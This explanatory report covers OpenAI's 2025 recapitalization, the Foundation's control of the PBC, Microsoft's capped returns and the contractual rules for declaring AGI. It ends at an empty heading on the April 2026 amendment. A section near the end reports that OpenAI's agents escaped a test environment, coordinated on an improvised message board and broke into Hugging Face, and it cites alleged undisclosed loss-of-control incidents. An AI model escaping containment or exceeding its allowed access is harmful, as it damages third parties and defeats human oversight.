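# OpenAI's October 2025 recapitalization and the rules for declaring AGI

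## Why did it matter who could declare AGI at OpenAI?

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, began in 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory. On 28 October 2025 it completed a change of ownership that it called the recapitalization. Investors and employees exchanged their rights to a limited share of profits for ordinary shares in a new company, OpenAI Group PBC (the PBC). The PBC is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. The original nonprofit, OpenAI, Inc., became the OpenAI Foundation (the Foundation) and kept control of the PBC.

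OpenAI and Microsoft, its largest outside investor, announced a new contract the same day. Part of it dealt with artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most of the work people do. Since 2019 OpenAI had licensed Microsoft only technology that fell short of AGI, and by OpenAI's account the nonprofit's board would determine when AGI had arrived. OpenAI could therefore decide on its own that Microsoft's rights had reached their limit, in a partnership worth tens of billions of dollars. These terms, known as the AGI clause, date back to OpenAI's attempt to raise commercial money without giving investors the AGI it hoped to build.

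### The Charter's definition makes a poor contract test

In its Charter, a short statement of principles from April 2018, OpenAI said its mission was to ensure that AGI "benefits all of humanity". It defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work".

OpenAI attached commitments to the term AGI. It said its primary fiduciary duty was to humanity. It also promised that if another safety-conscious project with compatible values came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start helping. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the other project would succeed within two years.

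The definition is precise enough for a mission statement, but a contract needs more precision because two parties with opposed interests must be able to tell whether the condition holds on a given day. The word "most" is ambiguous. A system that did nearly all office work and no physical work might meet the definition if work is weighted by wages, but not if it is weighted by hours worked worldwide, which include farming, building and caring. "Outperform humans" could mean beating the typical worker or the best one, and the definition doesn't mention cost. What counts as "economically valuable" also changes as AI improves. Once a machine does a task very cheaply, people stop paying much for it, so the task becomes a smaller part of the economy that the test is supposed to measure. The definition also doesn't specify who decides whether it has been met.

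OpenAI itself described AGI in more than one way. When it announced its first deal with Microsoft in July 2019, it described an AGI as a system that masters a field of study to world-expert level, and masters more fields than any one human (OpenAI, 2019). A system that gave brilliant scientific advice but couldn't run a warehouse could meet that description but not the Charter's.

### The capped-profit company

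In March 2019, OpenAI (2019) said that it expected to spend billions of dollars on computing and staff, and that no existing legal form suited both raising money from investors and pursuing its mission. It therefore created OpenAI LP, a "capped-profit" company under the nonprofit. Investors and employees could earn returns up to a ceiling that each negotiated in advance, and everything above the ceiling belonged to the nonprofit.

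The first round of investors could receive at most 100 times their investment. In TechCrunch's example, someone who put in $10 million would hit the cap only after that stake had returned $1 billion. This is a generous limit that an ordinary company would rarely reach. But OpenAI expected that, if it succeeded, it would create orders of magnitude more value than it would owe investors and staff, and the surplus would go to the nonprofit.

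The nonprofit's board also governed the company. Only a minority of board members could hold financial stakes in it, and only members without stakes could vote on decisions where investors' interests might conflict with the mission, including decisions about payouts. Investors and employees signed agreements accepting that the company's obligation to the Charter came first, even if that meant losing some or all of their stake.

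Microsoft's own ceilings became public through the lawsuit that Elon Musk, an early donor and former board member, brought against OpenAI and Microsoft. Ithildin's *Musk v Altman 4:24-cv-04722*, a compilation drawn from court filings, gives them round by round:

| Investment | Amount | Ceiling on returns | Multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2019 | $1 billion | $20 billion | 20 |
| March 2021 | $2 billion | $12 billion | 6 |
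| January 2023 | $10 billion | $60 billion | 6 |

The ceilings add up to $92 billion, the same total that Bloomberg's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026) reports from Microsoft planning documents disclosed at the trial. The multiples fell over time, as OpenAI had predicted in 2019.

But the ceiling could rise. Under the terms in a January 2023 memo to Microsoft's board, which California Insider described in its trial coverage, the $92 billion would grow by 20 percent a year from 2025 until Microsoft had received its target. (Ithildin's summary applies the increase only to the $60 billion from the 2023 round.) At that rate, a sum more than doubles in four years (1.2⁴ ≈ 2.07). The longer OpenAI took to pay, the more Microsoft would have to receive before the nonprofit got its surplus. Employees also had a large claim, through a vehicle that had a target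 of $150 billion, according to Ithildin.

### What Microsoft would lose, and who could take it away

The cap limited how much money investors could make from AGI, but it didn't stop them from acquiring rights to the technology itself. The AGI clause was meant to prevent that.

In July 2019 Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI and became its exclusive cloud provider. OpenAI said it would cover its costs by licensing "some of our pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as the preferred partner for bringing them to market. It said that building its own product would mean changing its focus. Greg Brockman, then OpenAI's chairman and chief technology officer, told Fortune (2019) that OpenAI could license any given technology but did not have to, and that it would refuse even a pre-AGI licence that conflicted with its mission.

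The contract behind this announcement stayed private until the Musk trial in 2026. It runs to 36 pages and repeats the Charter's definition almost word for word, according to TechYes' *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026). The one small difference is that the contract has "a highly autonomous system" where the Charter has "systems". A collection of specialised systems that together outperformed people might therefore satisfy a literal reading of the Charter but not of the contract. All the other difficulties with the definition carried over into the contract, on which Microsoft's rights depended.

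OpenAI eventually wrote on its web page about its structure that the nonprofit's board "determines when we've attained AGI," in a passage that CryptoSlate's *AGI is excluded from IP licenses with Microsoft* quoted. OpenAI added that it excluded AGI from its intellectual-property licences and other commercial terms with Microsoft.

OpenAI's wording applies the exclusion to the AGI system, which suggests that Microsoft would have kept its licence to earlier models. TechRepublic's *How OpenAI’s Corporate Structure Works and Why Changing It Matters* describes a harsher rule, under which Microsoft's existing licences and commercial terms end once the board announces AGI. OpenAI's wording is better evidence of what OpenAI thought it had agreed to, though a web page is not a contract. Even the milder rule would have harmed Microsoft, which had built products on OpenAI's models and would have been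 left with ageing ones while OpenAI took the successor elsewhere or held it back.

Declaring AGI would have let OpenAI withhold its most valuable technology from Microsoft, its most important customer. It would also have endangered the relationship that supplied OpenAI's money and much of its computing, which gave the board a reason to hesitate. The power to declare AGI was useful even if never exercised, because Microsoft had to plan for the possibility that it would be.

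### The $100 billion test

In 2023, the two companies made a further agreement that set a financial threshold for AGI. The Information, a technology news site, reported the terms in December 2024 from documents that OpenAI had given to investors. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) reproduces the key passage. OpenAI would achieve AGI "only when" it had developed systems that could generate the maximum total profits to which its earliest investors were entitled, about $100 billion. Microsoft's share was $93 billion, according to The Deep View, close to the $92 billion in the trial documents.

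"Only when" makes the profits a necessary condition for AGI, and The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* describes them as an addition to a definition much like the Charter's. Willison's reading, that AGI had become whatever could earn $100 billion, is therefore a little too strong. A lucrative but narrow product would not have qualified. Neither would a system that could do most human work but that nobody could turn into enough profit, and this second case is the one that should bother anyone who cares about the mission. In 2019, commercial claims on OpenAI's technology stopped at AGI, but under the 2023 terms OpenAI could not reach that point until its technology could earn enough to pay those claims in full.

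This gave Microsoft a good deal of protection. The Decoder noted that OpenAI was losing money and did not expect its first annual profit until 2029. An early declaration would therefore have been hard to defend. The board kept its role in determining AGI, but Microsoft now had a standard it could use to dispute its decision.

The test was still awkward. As reported, it concerns the *ability* to generate profits, so OpenAI might have satisfied it before Microsoft received the money. Showing that ability means forecasting earnings, and the passage that Willison reproduces sets no period for earning the $100 billion. If the test followed investors' entitlements as they grew, the profit needed to meet it would also have risen every year, because Microsoft's entitlement was due to grow by 20 percent a year from 2025.

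The clause may also have mattered less in the near term than its fame suggests. A source told The Information that Microsoft would get access to any technology OpenAI developed by 2030, The Decoder reported. If so, Microsoft would have lost much less from a declaration in 2027, for example, than OpenAI's public wording implied.

Meanwhile, both chief executives had become critical of the idea of an AGI moment. Microsoft's Satya Nadella said in a February 2025 podcast that claiming such a milestone would be "nonsensical benchmark hacking", and OpenAI's Sam Altman called AGI "not a super useful term" that August, according to The Decoder. OpenAI had written in March 2025 that it now saw the first AGI as one point along a series of increasingly useful systems. That view of AI development is reasonable, but it is hard to reconcile with a contract in which rights change on the day somebody declares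 AGI.

### How the restructuring came about

OpenAI had considered loosening the nonprofit's control well before the public heard of it. In February 2022 Altman shared restructuring plans with Microsoft, according to Ithildin's summary of a court order in the Musk case. One aim was to remove the nonprofit "from formal control to mitigate private benefit risk". Under charity law's rules on private benefit, a charity may not run its affairs for the gain of private parties, and a nonprofit in charge of a fast-growing commercial business can be accused of doing so.

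News broke in September 2024 of a plan to take control away from the nonprofit's board, according to Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*. That December, OpenAI proposed that its for-profit arm become a public benefit corporation and run the business. The nonprofit would give up control, hold shares in the corporation, and spend the proceeds on charitable work.

The attorneys general of Delaware and California could each have blocked this plan, according to Obsolete's *Four Predictions About OpenAI's Plans To Retain Nonprofit Control*. OpenAI, Inc. is a Delaware corporation headquartered in California, and each state's attorney general oversees charities there. Opponents of the restructuring pressed them to act. Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter* based its argument on the Charter and the 2019 structure, in which OpenAI had placed its financial and competitive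 goals below its charitable purpose. The opponents argued that control over the company served that purpose in a way that owning shares could not. A shareholder without control can give money away, but it cannot stop a product launch or decide what counts as AGI.

In May 2025 OpenAI dropped that part of the plan. Bret Taylor, who chaired the nonprofit's board, announced after discussions with both offices that the nonprofit would continue to oversee and control the business. Obsolete immediately asked what "control" would mean in practice and whether the profit caps would survive. The structure OpenAI eventually adopted has no caps, and OpenAI says every shareholder shares proportionally in any rise in the company's value. The nonprofit kept its authority but exchanged its claim to everything above the investors' caps for ordinary equity.

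OpenAI had to finish the talks soon because investors in its two most recent funding rounds had reportedly obtained the right to claw back money if it did not remove its nonprofit controls by certain deadlines. Obsolete put the amount at $26.6 billion plus interest. After Taylor's announcement, OpenAI meant to keep the controls it had reportedly promised those investors it would remove, so it needed a structure they would accept anyway. Uncapped shares were the obvious thing to offer.

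The recapitalization also needed Microsoft's consent. According to Ithildin, Microsoft was one of only two members of the operating company, OpenAI Global, LLC. Its interest in that company carried the $92 billion target, and OpenAI could hardly exchange the interest for shares unless Microsoft agreed. The exchange was also difficult to price, because Microsoft would be trading a capped but growing claim for an uncapped stake in a company that investors valued at about $500 billion by October 2025. The AGI clause was in OpenAI's commercial contracts with Microsoft, so Microsoft could ask for changes to those contracts in return for its consent.

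Microsoft signed a nonbinding memorandum of understanding in September 2025 to work towards such a conversion. The attorneys general cleared the recapitalization in October, with conditions, after nearly a year of dialogue by OpenAI's count. When OpenAI (2025) announced the definitive agreement on 28 October, the first term it listed was Microsoft's support for forming the PBC. Nolan (2025) observed in Fortune that OpenAI now had its for-profit structure and billions of dollars in capital. Microsoft no longer had to take the OpenAI board's word on AGI, because an independent expert panel would have to verify any declaration.

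## Who owns OpenAI, and who controls it?

The Foundation owns about a quarter of the PBC but appoints all of its directors, because power over the board comes from a special class of stock that only the Foundation holds. Ordinary shares entitle their holders to part of the company's value but don't carry this power, so the other shareholders can't outvote the Foundation on directors as they could in a typical company.

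### The shares

When the recapitalization closed, the Foundation held 26 percent of the PBC and Microsoft roughly 27 percent, according to OpenAI. Current and former employees and other investors held the remaining 47 percent. OpenAI valued the Foundation's stake at about $130 billion, and Fortune (2025) put Microsoft's at around $135 billion. Both figures imply that the whole company was worth about $500 billion (130/0.26 = 135/0.27 = 500).

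These percentages shrink when the PBC sells new shares to others. In March 2026 OpenAI raised $122 billion at a valuation of $852 billion, including the new money. If it issued new shares for the whole sum, existing shareholders kept 730/852 of the company. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition critical of the restructuring, estimated that the Foundation's stake would then have fallen to 22.3 percent. The same arithmetic gives Microsoft about 23.1 percent, assuming it bought none of the new shares.

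| Holder | October 2025 | After March 2026 (estimate) |
|---|---|---|
| Foundation | 26%, $130 billion | 22.3%, $190 billion |
| Microsoft | 27%, $135 billion | 23.1%, $197 billion |
| Employees and other investors | 47%, $235 billion | 54.6%, $465 billion |

Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026) quotes a New York Times report on the Foundation's tax filing, which lists $140.2 billion in shares and $26.8 billion in rights to further shares at the end of 2025. The Foundation had started that year with about $14 million on hand. If it still held 26 percent of the company, the value of its shares implies that the whole company was worth about $539 billion. The Foundation is now the largest charity in the United States by estimated assets, almost all of which are shares or rights to shares in one private company.

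The rights to further shares are presumably the warrant that the Foundation received in the recapitalization, which lets it obtain shares later on agreed terms. OpenAI says the Foundation will receive "significant additional equity" if the PBC's share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years, with more shares the further the price exceeds that target. If the PBC issued no new shares, a tenfold rise would make it worth more than $5 trillion. OpenAI's description doesn't give the number of shares, so outsiders can't check its claim that the Foundation is positioned to be the largest single long-term beneficiary of OpenAI's success.

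### What the nonprofit gave up

Under the capped-profit structure, the nonprofit had a claim to everything above the investors' ceilings. A simplified model shows what it exchanged for its 26 percent. Let V be the total value that OpenAI has to share out, and let C be the most that investors and employees together could ever receive. The old structure paid the nonprofit nothing until V passed C, and V − C after that. The new shares pay it 0.26V at any value. The old claim therefore pays more when

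V − C > 0.26V, or V > C/0.74 ≈ 1.35C.

For illustration, suppose that C is $500 billion:

| Value of OpenAI (V) | Old claim (V − C) | New shares (0.26V) |
|---|---|---|
| $500 billion | nothing | $130 billion |
| $676 billion | $176 billion | $176 billion |
| $1 trillion | $500 billion | $260 billion |
| $5 trillion | $4.5 trillion | $1.3 trillion |

The model leaves out the timing of payments, dilution from later funding and the warrant. The real C is also uncertain. Microsoft's $92 billion target and the employee vehicle's $150 billion come to $242 billion, but other investors had claims too, and Microsoft's was due to grow every year. Whatever C was, the recapitalization leaves the nonprofit better off if OpenAI does moderately well and worse off if it becomes enormously valuable, which is the outcome OpenAI had designed the cap for.

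The writer Zvi Mowshowitz argued that a fair price would have left the nonprofit with more than half of the shares, because it was selling a claim that could be worth trillions if AGI went well. Transformer reported this argument alongside OpenAI's answer, the warrant. The warrant gives back some of the upside, but only after a tenfold rise. In the example above, the old claim is worth more than the new shares once the company's value passes $676 billion, but the warrant adds nothing until the company is worth trillions.

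A better defence of OpenAI is that the nonprofit could receive money sooner. Taylor (2025) wrote in *Built to benefit everyone* that the nonprofit now had "a direct path to major resources before AGI arrives". Under the old terms, it might have waited many years while Microsoft and others collected their returns. Money for preparing society for AGI is much more useful before AGI arrives than after.

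That is a reason to accept shares, though it doesn't show that 26 percent was enough. OpenAI's board took advice from independent financial advisers. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, hired the investment bank Moelis & Company to analyse the deal, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). California agreed not to object, relying partly on OpenAI's representation that the terms were financially fair or reasonable to the nonprofit.

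### How the Foundation controls the PBC

The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* with OpenAI, dated 27 October 2025 (the California memorandum), is the fullest public account of the Foundation's powers. Most of these powers come from the Foundation's special shares, called Class N stock. As long as the Foundation holds these shares, only its board can appoint the PBC's directors, and it can also remove them.

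The Foundation has the sole right to appoint directors, but Not For Private Gain's first assessment of the deal, from November 2025, found that the Foundation's right to remove them was not exclusive. Someone else could therefore dismiss a director the Foundation wanted to keep, although the Foundation would choose the replacement.

Class N stock also carries a set of vetoes. Under the California memorandum, the PBC needs the Foundation's written approval to:

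- amend its corporate governance guidelines;
- amend the article of its certificate of incorporation that states the mission;
- agree to a sale of the company, or of its material assets;
- issue more Class N stock;
- create other shares that can vote on the election of directors, with an exception for some Class B shares, such as those it issues in acquisitions;
- change its certificate or bylaws in ways that disproportionately harm the holder of Class N stock.

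These vetoes protect the Foundation's position and the wording of the mission. The PBC doesn't need the Foundation's approval for ordinary business, such as launching a product, signing a computing contract or selling shares that carry no vote for directors. If the Foundation's board dislikes such a decision, its main remedy is to replace the PBC's directors.

On safety and security issues, however, the PBC's certificate of incorporation requires its directors to consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. Jennings defended the settlement by saying that OpenAI had committed to a structure that "requires primacy for safety and security". Not For Private Gain regards the restructuring as a major loss for the public, but considers this rule the most important concession that the attorneys general obtained.

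How much the rule achieves depends on which decisions count as safety decisions. Somebody has to classify each decision before the rule can apply, and OpenAI has not publicly explained where it draws the line. Suppose the PBC brings a release forward by three months because a rival is about to launch. If staff would have spent those months testing the model, this is a safety decision as well as a commercial one, and the directors should ignore the rival's effect on revenue.

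The Foundation can intervene more directly through its board's Safety and Security Committee. The California memorandum requires a contract between the PBC and the Foundation that gives the committee "an effective approval right" over the PBC's actions on safety and security. The committee can require safeguards or halt a model's release, even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, may not serve on the PBC's board, but he can attend all its meetings and must receive the information its directors regularly get. The memorandum doesn't bar the committee's other members from the PBC's board.

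Other conditions are meant to give the Foundation some independence from the company it controls. Within a year of the recapitalization, a second director had to serve only on the Foundation's board. The PBC must also supply, free of charge, the staff, research and technology that the Foundation reasonably needs. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the Foundation's board decides.

The PBC must publish a report at least once a year on its progress toward the mission. The Foundation must also give California's attorney general at least 21 days' written notice before it consents to a change of control, a change to the PBC's mission or a material reduction in its own Class N rights. A notice that omits required information doesn't count as filed. The attorney general's office can use the three weeks to demand information, hire experts at the Foundation's expense and, if necessary, go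 to court, but the notice doesn't give it a veto.

Not For Private Gain compared the California and Delaware agreements and found a Delaware counterpart for almost every California term. The exceptions are that only California obtained promises about keeping OpenAI's headquarters and charitable assets in the state, and only California gets notice before either headquarters leaves. Delaware's attorney general represents a broader group, however, because under Delaware law the office represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, and OpenAI's mission names "all of humanity" as the beneficiary.

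### Has the Foundation used its powers?

The best evidence that it has is Kolter's testimony in May 2026 at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. He said that the committee had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed, that its requests for more information had caused other delays, and that nobody had pushed back. Not For Private Gain, which quotes the transcript, counts this as compliance but notes that the details remain unknown. Because the dates are unknown, one or both delays may have come before the recapitalization. The company also went along with the requests, so they don't show what would happen if it resisted.

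Musk's lawsuit had not changed the structure by September 2026. The Foundation still held its Class N stock, and the PBC had not amended its certificate of incorporation.

The overlap between the two boards is a larger problem for the Foundation's independence. At the recapitalization, Kolter was the only one of the Foundation's eight directors who did not also join the PBC's board. In July 2026 OpenAI added two bank executives, David Vélez and Robin Vince, to both boards. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, joined only the Foundation's board on 9 September, which met the condition requiring a second separate director. The *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review from October 2026, calls his appointment a last-minute step that did "the bare minimum", although by its own count he joined about six weeks before the deadline.

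That still leaves nine of the Foundation's 11 directors on the PBC's board. If the Foundation wanted to replace that board, most of the people voting would be deciding whether to remove themselves. OpenAI says it chose overlapping boards to avoid "fragmented governance", and directors who attend the PBC's meetings know the business they supervise. But Kolter learns about the business as an observer without a seat on the PBC's board, and more directors could do the same.

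Directors' business interests also complicate the question of who controls OpenAI. Before Christiano joined the board, Not For Private Gain counted six of ten Foundation directors with commercial ties to OpenAI or its market. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, runs Sierra, a company that builds chatbots on OpenAI's models. Adam D'Angelo runs Quora, whose Poe service is a major OpenAI customer. According to the *OpenAI Report Card*, D'Angelo and Sam Altman also held personal stakes in Cerebras when OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract with it, about two months after the California memorandum.

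Such ties don't prove that anyone put private interests first, but they matter for the requirement that most of the PBC's directors be independent, because the memorandum lets the PBC's own board decide whether a relationship compromises a director's judgment. The PBC's chief compliance officer also helps provide the annual training that directors who serve on both boards must take on their separate duties.

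The Foundation may also lack the staff to supervise the PBC. As of September, Not For Private Gain had found no public evidence of employees dedicated to oversight, and the Foundation had no chief executive. At the trial, Taylor called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization" and described the PBC as the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". His description fits poorly with an agreement that gives a committee of the nonprofit final authority on safety.

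### The Hugging Face incident and California's lawsuit

In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents escaped their isolated environment during a cybersecurity evaluation and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. There had been warnings as early as May, when a team at OpenAI noticed agents communicating on an improvised message board but did not understand what it meant. In late June, responders linked suspicious activity to the evaluation but advised that stopping it "was not required".

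Not For Private Gain cites this and other incidents when it rates OpenAI "potentially noncompliant" with the rule that directors consider only the mission. The public evidence for that rating is thin. The rule restricts directors' reasons for acting, so a bad security decision by engineers doesn't by itself break it. Nothing public shows that the decision to continue the evaluation reached the directors, let alone that they weighed profits.

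The incident is better evidence of a weakness in the committee's position. Its best-known power is to halt a release, but this attack came from models under test, including one that OpenAI had not released. The committee's mandate extends to "model development", so it could have required stricter testing. But its part-time members would have needed to know about the earlier escapes, and OpenAI has not disclosed whether anyone told them. OpenAI has said that the committee is overseeing its investigation. In August the company paused a significant part of its work on Astra, its next model, until it could meet stricter security requirements. The mission rule is supposed to produce costly choices like this one, though the committee's part in it is unclear.

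The annual report could answer some of these questions. The memorandum doesn't set a publication date, but the first anniversary of the recapitalization passed on 28 October 2026. Not For Private Gain had found no report by early September, and none appears to have been published by early December.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued both the Foundation and the PBC on 16 November 2026. He alleges that OpenAI misled and endangered the public by developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards. According to *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026), the state considers the Hugging Face attack "entirely foreseeable". The state also alleges that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but publicly disclosed only 27.

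Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports legal claims of unfair competition and public nuisance. Neither claim depends on OpenAI's memorandum with California, and nothing in Xinhua's account suggests that Bonta accuses OpenAI of breaching its terms. The memorandum didn't prevent the suit, since the attorney general reserved all rights when signing it.

Bonta is asking the court to stop the alleged practices, make the defendants give up any profits from them, and impose civil penalties of $2,500 per violation on each defendant. By suing the Foundation as well as the company it supervises, he is treating both as answerable. But any penalty the Foundation pays would come from charitable assets that his office is responsible for protecting.

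OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the lawsuit seemed to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI lab had identified. He also pointed to stronger safeguards and to the technical and independent reports OpenAI had published since the incident (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). His reply makes a fair point about the technology, but it doesn't answer the allegation that OpenAI misled the public about its own safety practices.

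### A stock-market listing would test the arrangement

On the day the recapitalization closed, Altman called a stock market listing "the most likely path" for the PBC because of how much capital it would need, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported. In August 2026, OpenAI's finance chief told employees that it would be a public company in 2027 or sooner.

A listing would not by itself end the Foundation's control. The PBC could sell ordinary shares to the public while the Foundation kept its power over the board through its Class N stock, even if its stake fell well below 22 percent. If the listing required new shares with votes on directors, or changes that harmed the Class N rights, the Foundation would normally have to approve them. California's attorney general would also get 21 days' notice before the Foundation consented to a material reduction in those rights.

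The risk is that the Foundation agrees to give up its Class N stock. Under the California memorandum, the Foundation's board makes that decision, and nine of its 11 members are also directors of the PBC, which would be raising the money. Investors have pushed in this direction before. OpenAI had reportedly promised backers in two earlier funding rounds that it would remove its nonprofit controls. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to confirm that the Class N powers and the Safety and Security Committee's approval right will survive a listing. The approval right rests on a contract that the Foundation and the PBC could agree to amend.

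## What would an AGI declaration have changed, and does it still change anything?

Under the contract that OpenAI and Microsoft announced on 28 October 2025, Microsoft could have lost money and some privileged access after an AGI declaration, but not its licence to OpenAI's models. An April 2026 amendment removed most of those effects. A declaration might still end Microsoft's access to OpenAI's confidential research methods, but neither company has said whether that term survives.

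### What the October 2025 contract tied to AGI

Under the contract, OpenAI would declare that it had reached AGI, and an independent expert panel would then verify the declaration. Nothing in the announcement suggests that the panel could act before OpenAI did, or that Microsoft could call on it. OpenAI also didn't specify who would make the declaration. The nonprofit's board had held that power under the earlier rule, but after the recapitalization "OpenAI" could mean either the Foundation or the PBC.

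Microsoft's rights had different end dates. In the table, IP is intellectual property, Azure is Microsoft's cloud service, and the API is the interface through which other companies' software uses OpenAI's models.

| What Microsoft had | When it would end |
|---|---|
| A share of OpenAI's revenue | When the panel verified AGI |
| Research IP, meaning OpenAI's confidential methods for developing models | When the panel verified AGI or at the end of 2030, whichever came first |
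| Exclusive IP rights, and Azure's exclusivity as the cloud for OpenAI's API | "Until" AGI |
| Rights to OpenAI's models and products | At the end of 2032 |

The biggest change from the earlier arrangement was that Microsoft's rights to models and products now covered models that OpenAI built after reaching AGI. OpenAI had previously said that Microsoft's licence excluded AGI. Microsoft would get the post-AGI models "with appropriate safety guardrails", which the companies didn't describe. It had no rights to OpenAI's consumer hardware.

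The research IP term is harder to interpret. Research IP included models that OpenAI meant only for internal use or research. It excluded model architectures, weights (the learned numbers that make up a trained model), the code for running and fine-tuning models, and data-centre technology, and Microsoft kept its rights to all of these. Lockwood, who summarised the announcement on a personal website, found the distinction unclear. It is especially puzzling for an internal model, which counts as research IP although its weights apparently don't. Anyone with the weights and the code to run them has the model. The ambiguity could have mattered a great deal, because OpenAI might have kept its first AGI in-house for a while. If that model was research IP, verification would have ended Microsoft's right to it until OpenAI released it.

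"Until" AGI is also ambiguous, since it could mean until OpenAI declares AGI or until the panel verifies it. Verification is the more sensible reading, because otherwise OpenAI could have ended Microsoft's exclusivity just by declaring AGI, which is the kind of move the panel was meant to prevent.

Microsoft also gained the right to pursue AGI alone or with other companies. *OpenAI has an AGI problem* pointed out that these companies could include OpenAI's competitors. A month earlier, Microsoft had begun buying AI from Anthropic, perhaps OpenAI's biggest rival.

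Microsoft could use OpenAI's IP to develop AGI. But until OpenAI declared AGI, the resulting models would be subject to "compute thresholds", apparently limits on the computing power Microsoft could use to train them. OpenAI gave no numbers, but said the thresholds were significantly larger than the systems then used to train leading models. Limits that high would not have constrained Microsoft at first, but would have started to matter as training runs grew, unless better methods let Microsoft build equally capable models with less computing power.

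The contract's other terms didn't depend on AGI. OpenAI committed to buying another $250 billion of Azure services, and Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal to supply OpenAI's computing. OpenAI could develop some products with other companies, but any API products they developed together had to run on Azure. It could also provide API access to US national security customers on any cloud, and release models with downloadable weights if they met certain capability criteria.

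### Three cases under the October terms

**If the panel verifies AGI in mid-2028**, OpenAI stops owing Microsoft a share of new revenue. It might still owe some money for earlier years, because the contract spread the payments over a longer period. Microsoft loses its rights to OpenAI's research IP about two and a half years early. It also loses its exclusivity, so other cloud companies can offer OpenAI's API. But it keeps its shares in the PBC and can use OpenAI's models, including released models that count as AGI, until the end of 2032.

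**If the panel rejects a declaration**, OpenAI keeps paying Microsoft a share of its revenue, and Microsoft keeps its rights to OpenAI's research. The compute thresholds applied only until OpenAI declared AGI, so on a literal reading the declaration frees Microsoft from them even though the panel disagrees. Microsoft can then use OpenAI's methods to train models of any size while still collecting its share of revenue, which leaves OpenAI worse off than if it had not declared AGI. The full contract may well deal with this. If it doesn't, OpenAI had a good reason not to declare AGI until it was confident that the panel would agree. The companies didn't say whether OpenAI could try again after a rejection.

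**If OpenAI never declares AGI**, the panel has nothing to verify. Microsoft's rights to research IP last through 2030, and its rights to models and products last through 2032. The announcement gives no end date for the revenue share without a declaration, which taken alone implies that OpenAI would pay indefinitely. But VectorShift's summary of Microsoft's results for July to September 2025 describes the revenue share and API exclusivity as lasting "through AGI or 2030". If that is right, a declaration could only have brought forward changes that were due by the end of 2030 anyway, and it would have saved OpenAI less the later it came.

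### Was the panel a good design?

OpenAI and Microsoft had opposite interests in the panel's decision. Verification would have ended OpenAI's payments and let it sell API access through other clouds, so Microsoft gained from every month of delay. Microsoft's stake in the PBC slightly reduced this conflict. If verification saved OpenAI $10 billion, Microsoft would lose $10 billion in payments, but its 27 percent stake would gain about $2.7 billion in value, leaving it $7.3 billion worse off before tax.

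OpenAI therefore had a motive to declare AGI early, and Altman had already talked as though it were close. *OpenAI has an AGI problem* quotes him writing in January 2025 that OpenAI was "now confident we know how to build AGI". TechRadar considered the panel one of the most important changes in the contract because OpenAI could no longer declare AGI on its own.

This is a strong argument for a panel. OpenAI could save billions if AGI were declared, so its own board is more likely to stretch the definition than outside experts with reputations to protect. Those experts are also better able than a judge to assess an AI system, and a disputed declaration might otherwise have ended up in court.

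The panel could block a premature declaration, but it couldn't make OpenAI issue an overdue one. Microsoft had little reason to press for one, since it stood to lose money and access.

The companies also didn't disclose who would choose the panel's members, how many it would have, what test it would apply, how long it could take or whether either company could appeal, so it's unclear how independent the panel was. Some of these details could have decided the outcome. Without a deadline, for example, OpenAI would have had to keep paying while the experts deliberated. If OpenAI had declared AGI in 2028 and the panel had confirmed it only in late 2030, OpenAI would have gained very little.

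The most serious gap is that OpenAI and Microsoft haven't published the contract's test for AGI. The Decoder's *Microsoft and OpenAI set their own rules for AGI* noted that, judging by their joint podcast, Altman and Nadella had no shared definition of AGI or timeline for it. The contract did contain a definition, since the companies referred to it in February 2026. It may be the Charter's wording, which the 2019 contract used, or it may include the 2023 condition about $100 billion in profits. These would call for different experts, because AI researchers and labour economists could judge whether a system outperforms people at most economically valuable work, but financial analysts would be better at forecasting how much OpenAI could earn from it.

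The contract's text hasn't turned up in the obvious places. The exhibits in Musk's lawsuit included the 2019 contract but apparently not the 2025 one. Microsoft's *Form 10-K* (2026), its annual report to US securities regulators, doesn't list the contract among its exhibits, and its main accounting note on OpenAI doesn't mention AGI. The note puts Microsoft's stake at about 25 percent, more than a simple calculation from OpenAI's March funding round implies. It also records $24.1 billion of revenue from commercial arrangements with OpenAI in the year to June 2026. That figure combines the revenue share with other business, such as Azure services, so it can't be used to calculate how much verification would have saved OpenAI.

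A public prospectus for OpenAI's stock-market listing might disclose more, but OpenAI filed for the listing confidentially, according to CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO*. In September it ruled out going public in 2026, according to The National's *OpenAI rules out 2026 IPO as Sam Altman flags AI safety risks* (2026).

Keeping the test hidden from outsiders is not much of a problem in a dispute about payments, because companies often settle commercial disputes in private and both sides presumably knew what they had signed. But a verified AGI declaration would also have been news around the world, and many people would have taken it as a scientific finding, even though no outsider could have checked whether the panel had applied a demanding test or an easy one.

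The Decoder argued that AGI had become a bargaining chip, a label the companies could apply or withdraw. Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, lent this some support when they discussed their goal of a fully autonomous AI researcher by March 2028. The Decoder reported that they said they would "define what that means" at that point. The panel made it harder for OpenAI to apply the AGI label alone, but the two companies could still agree to change the rules.

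### The April 2026 amendment

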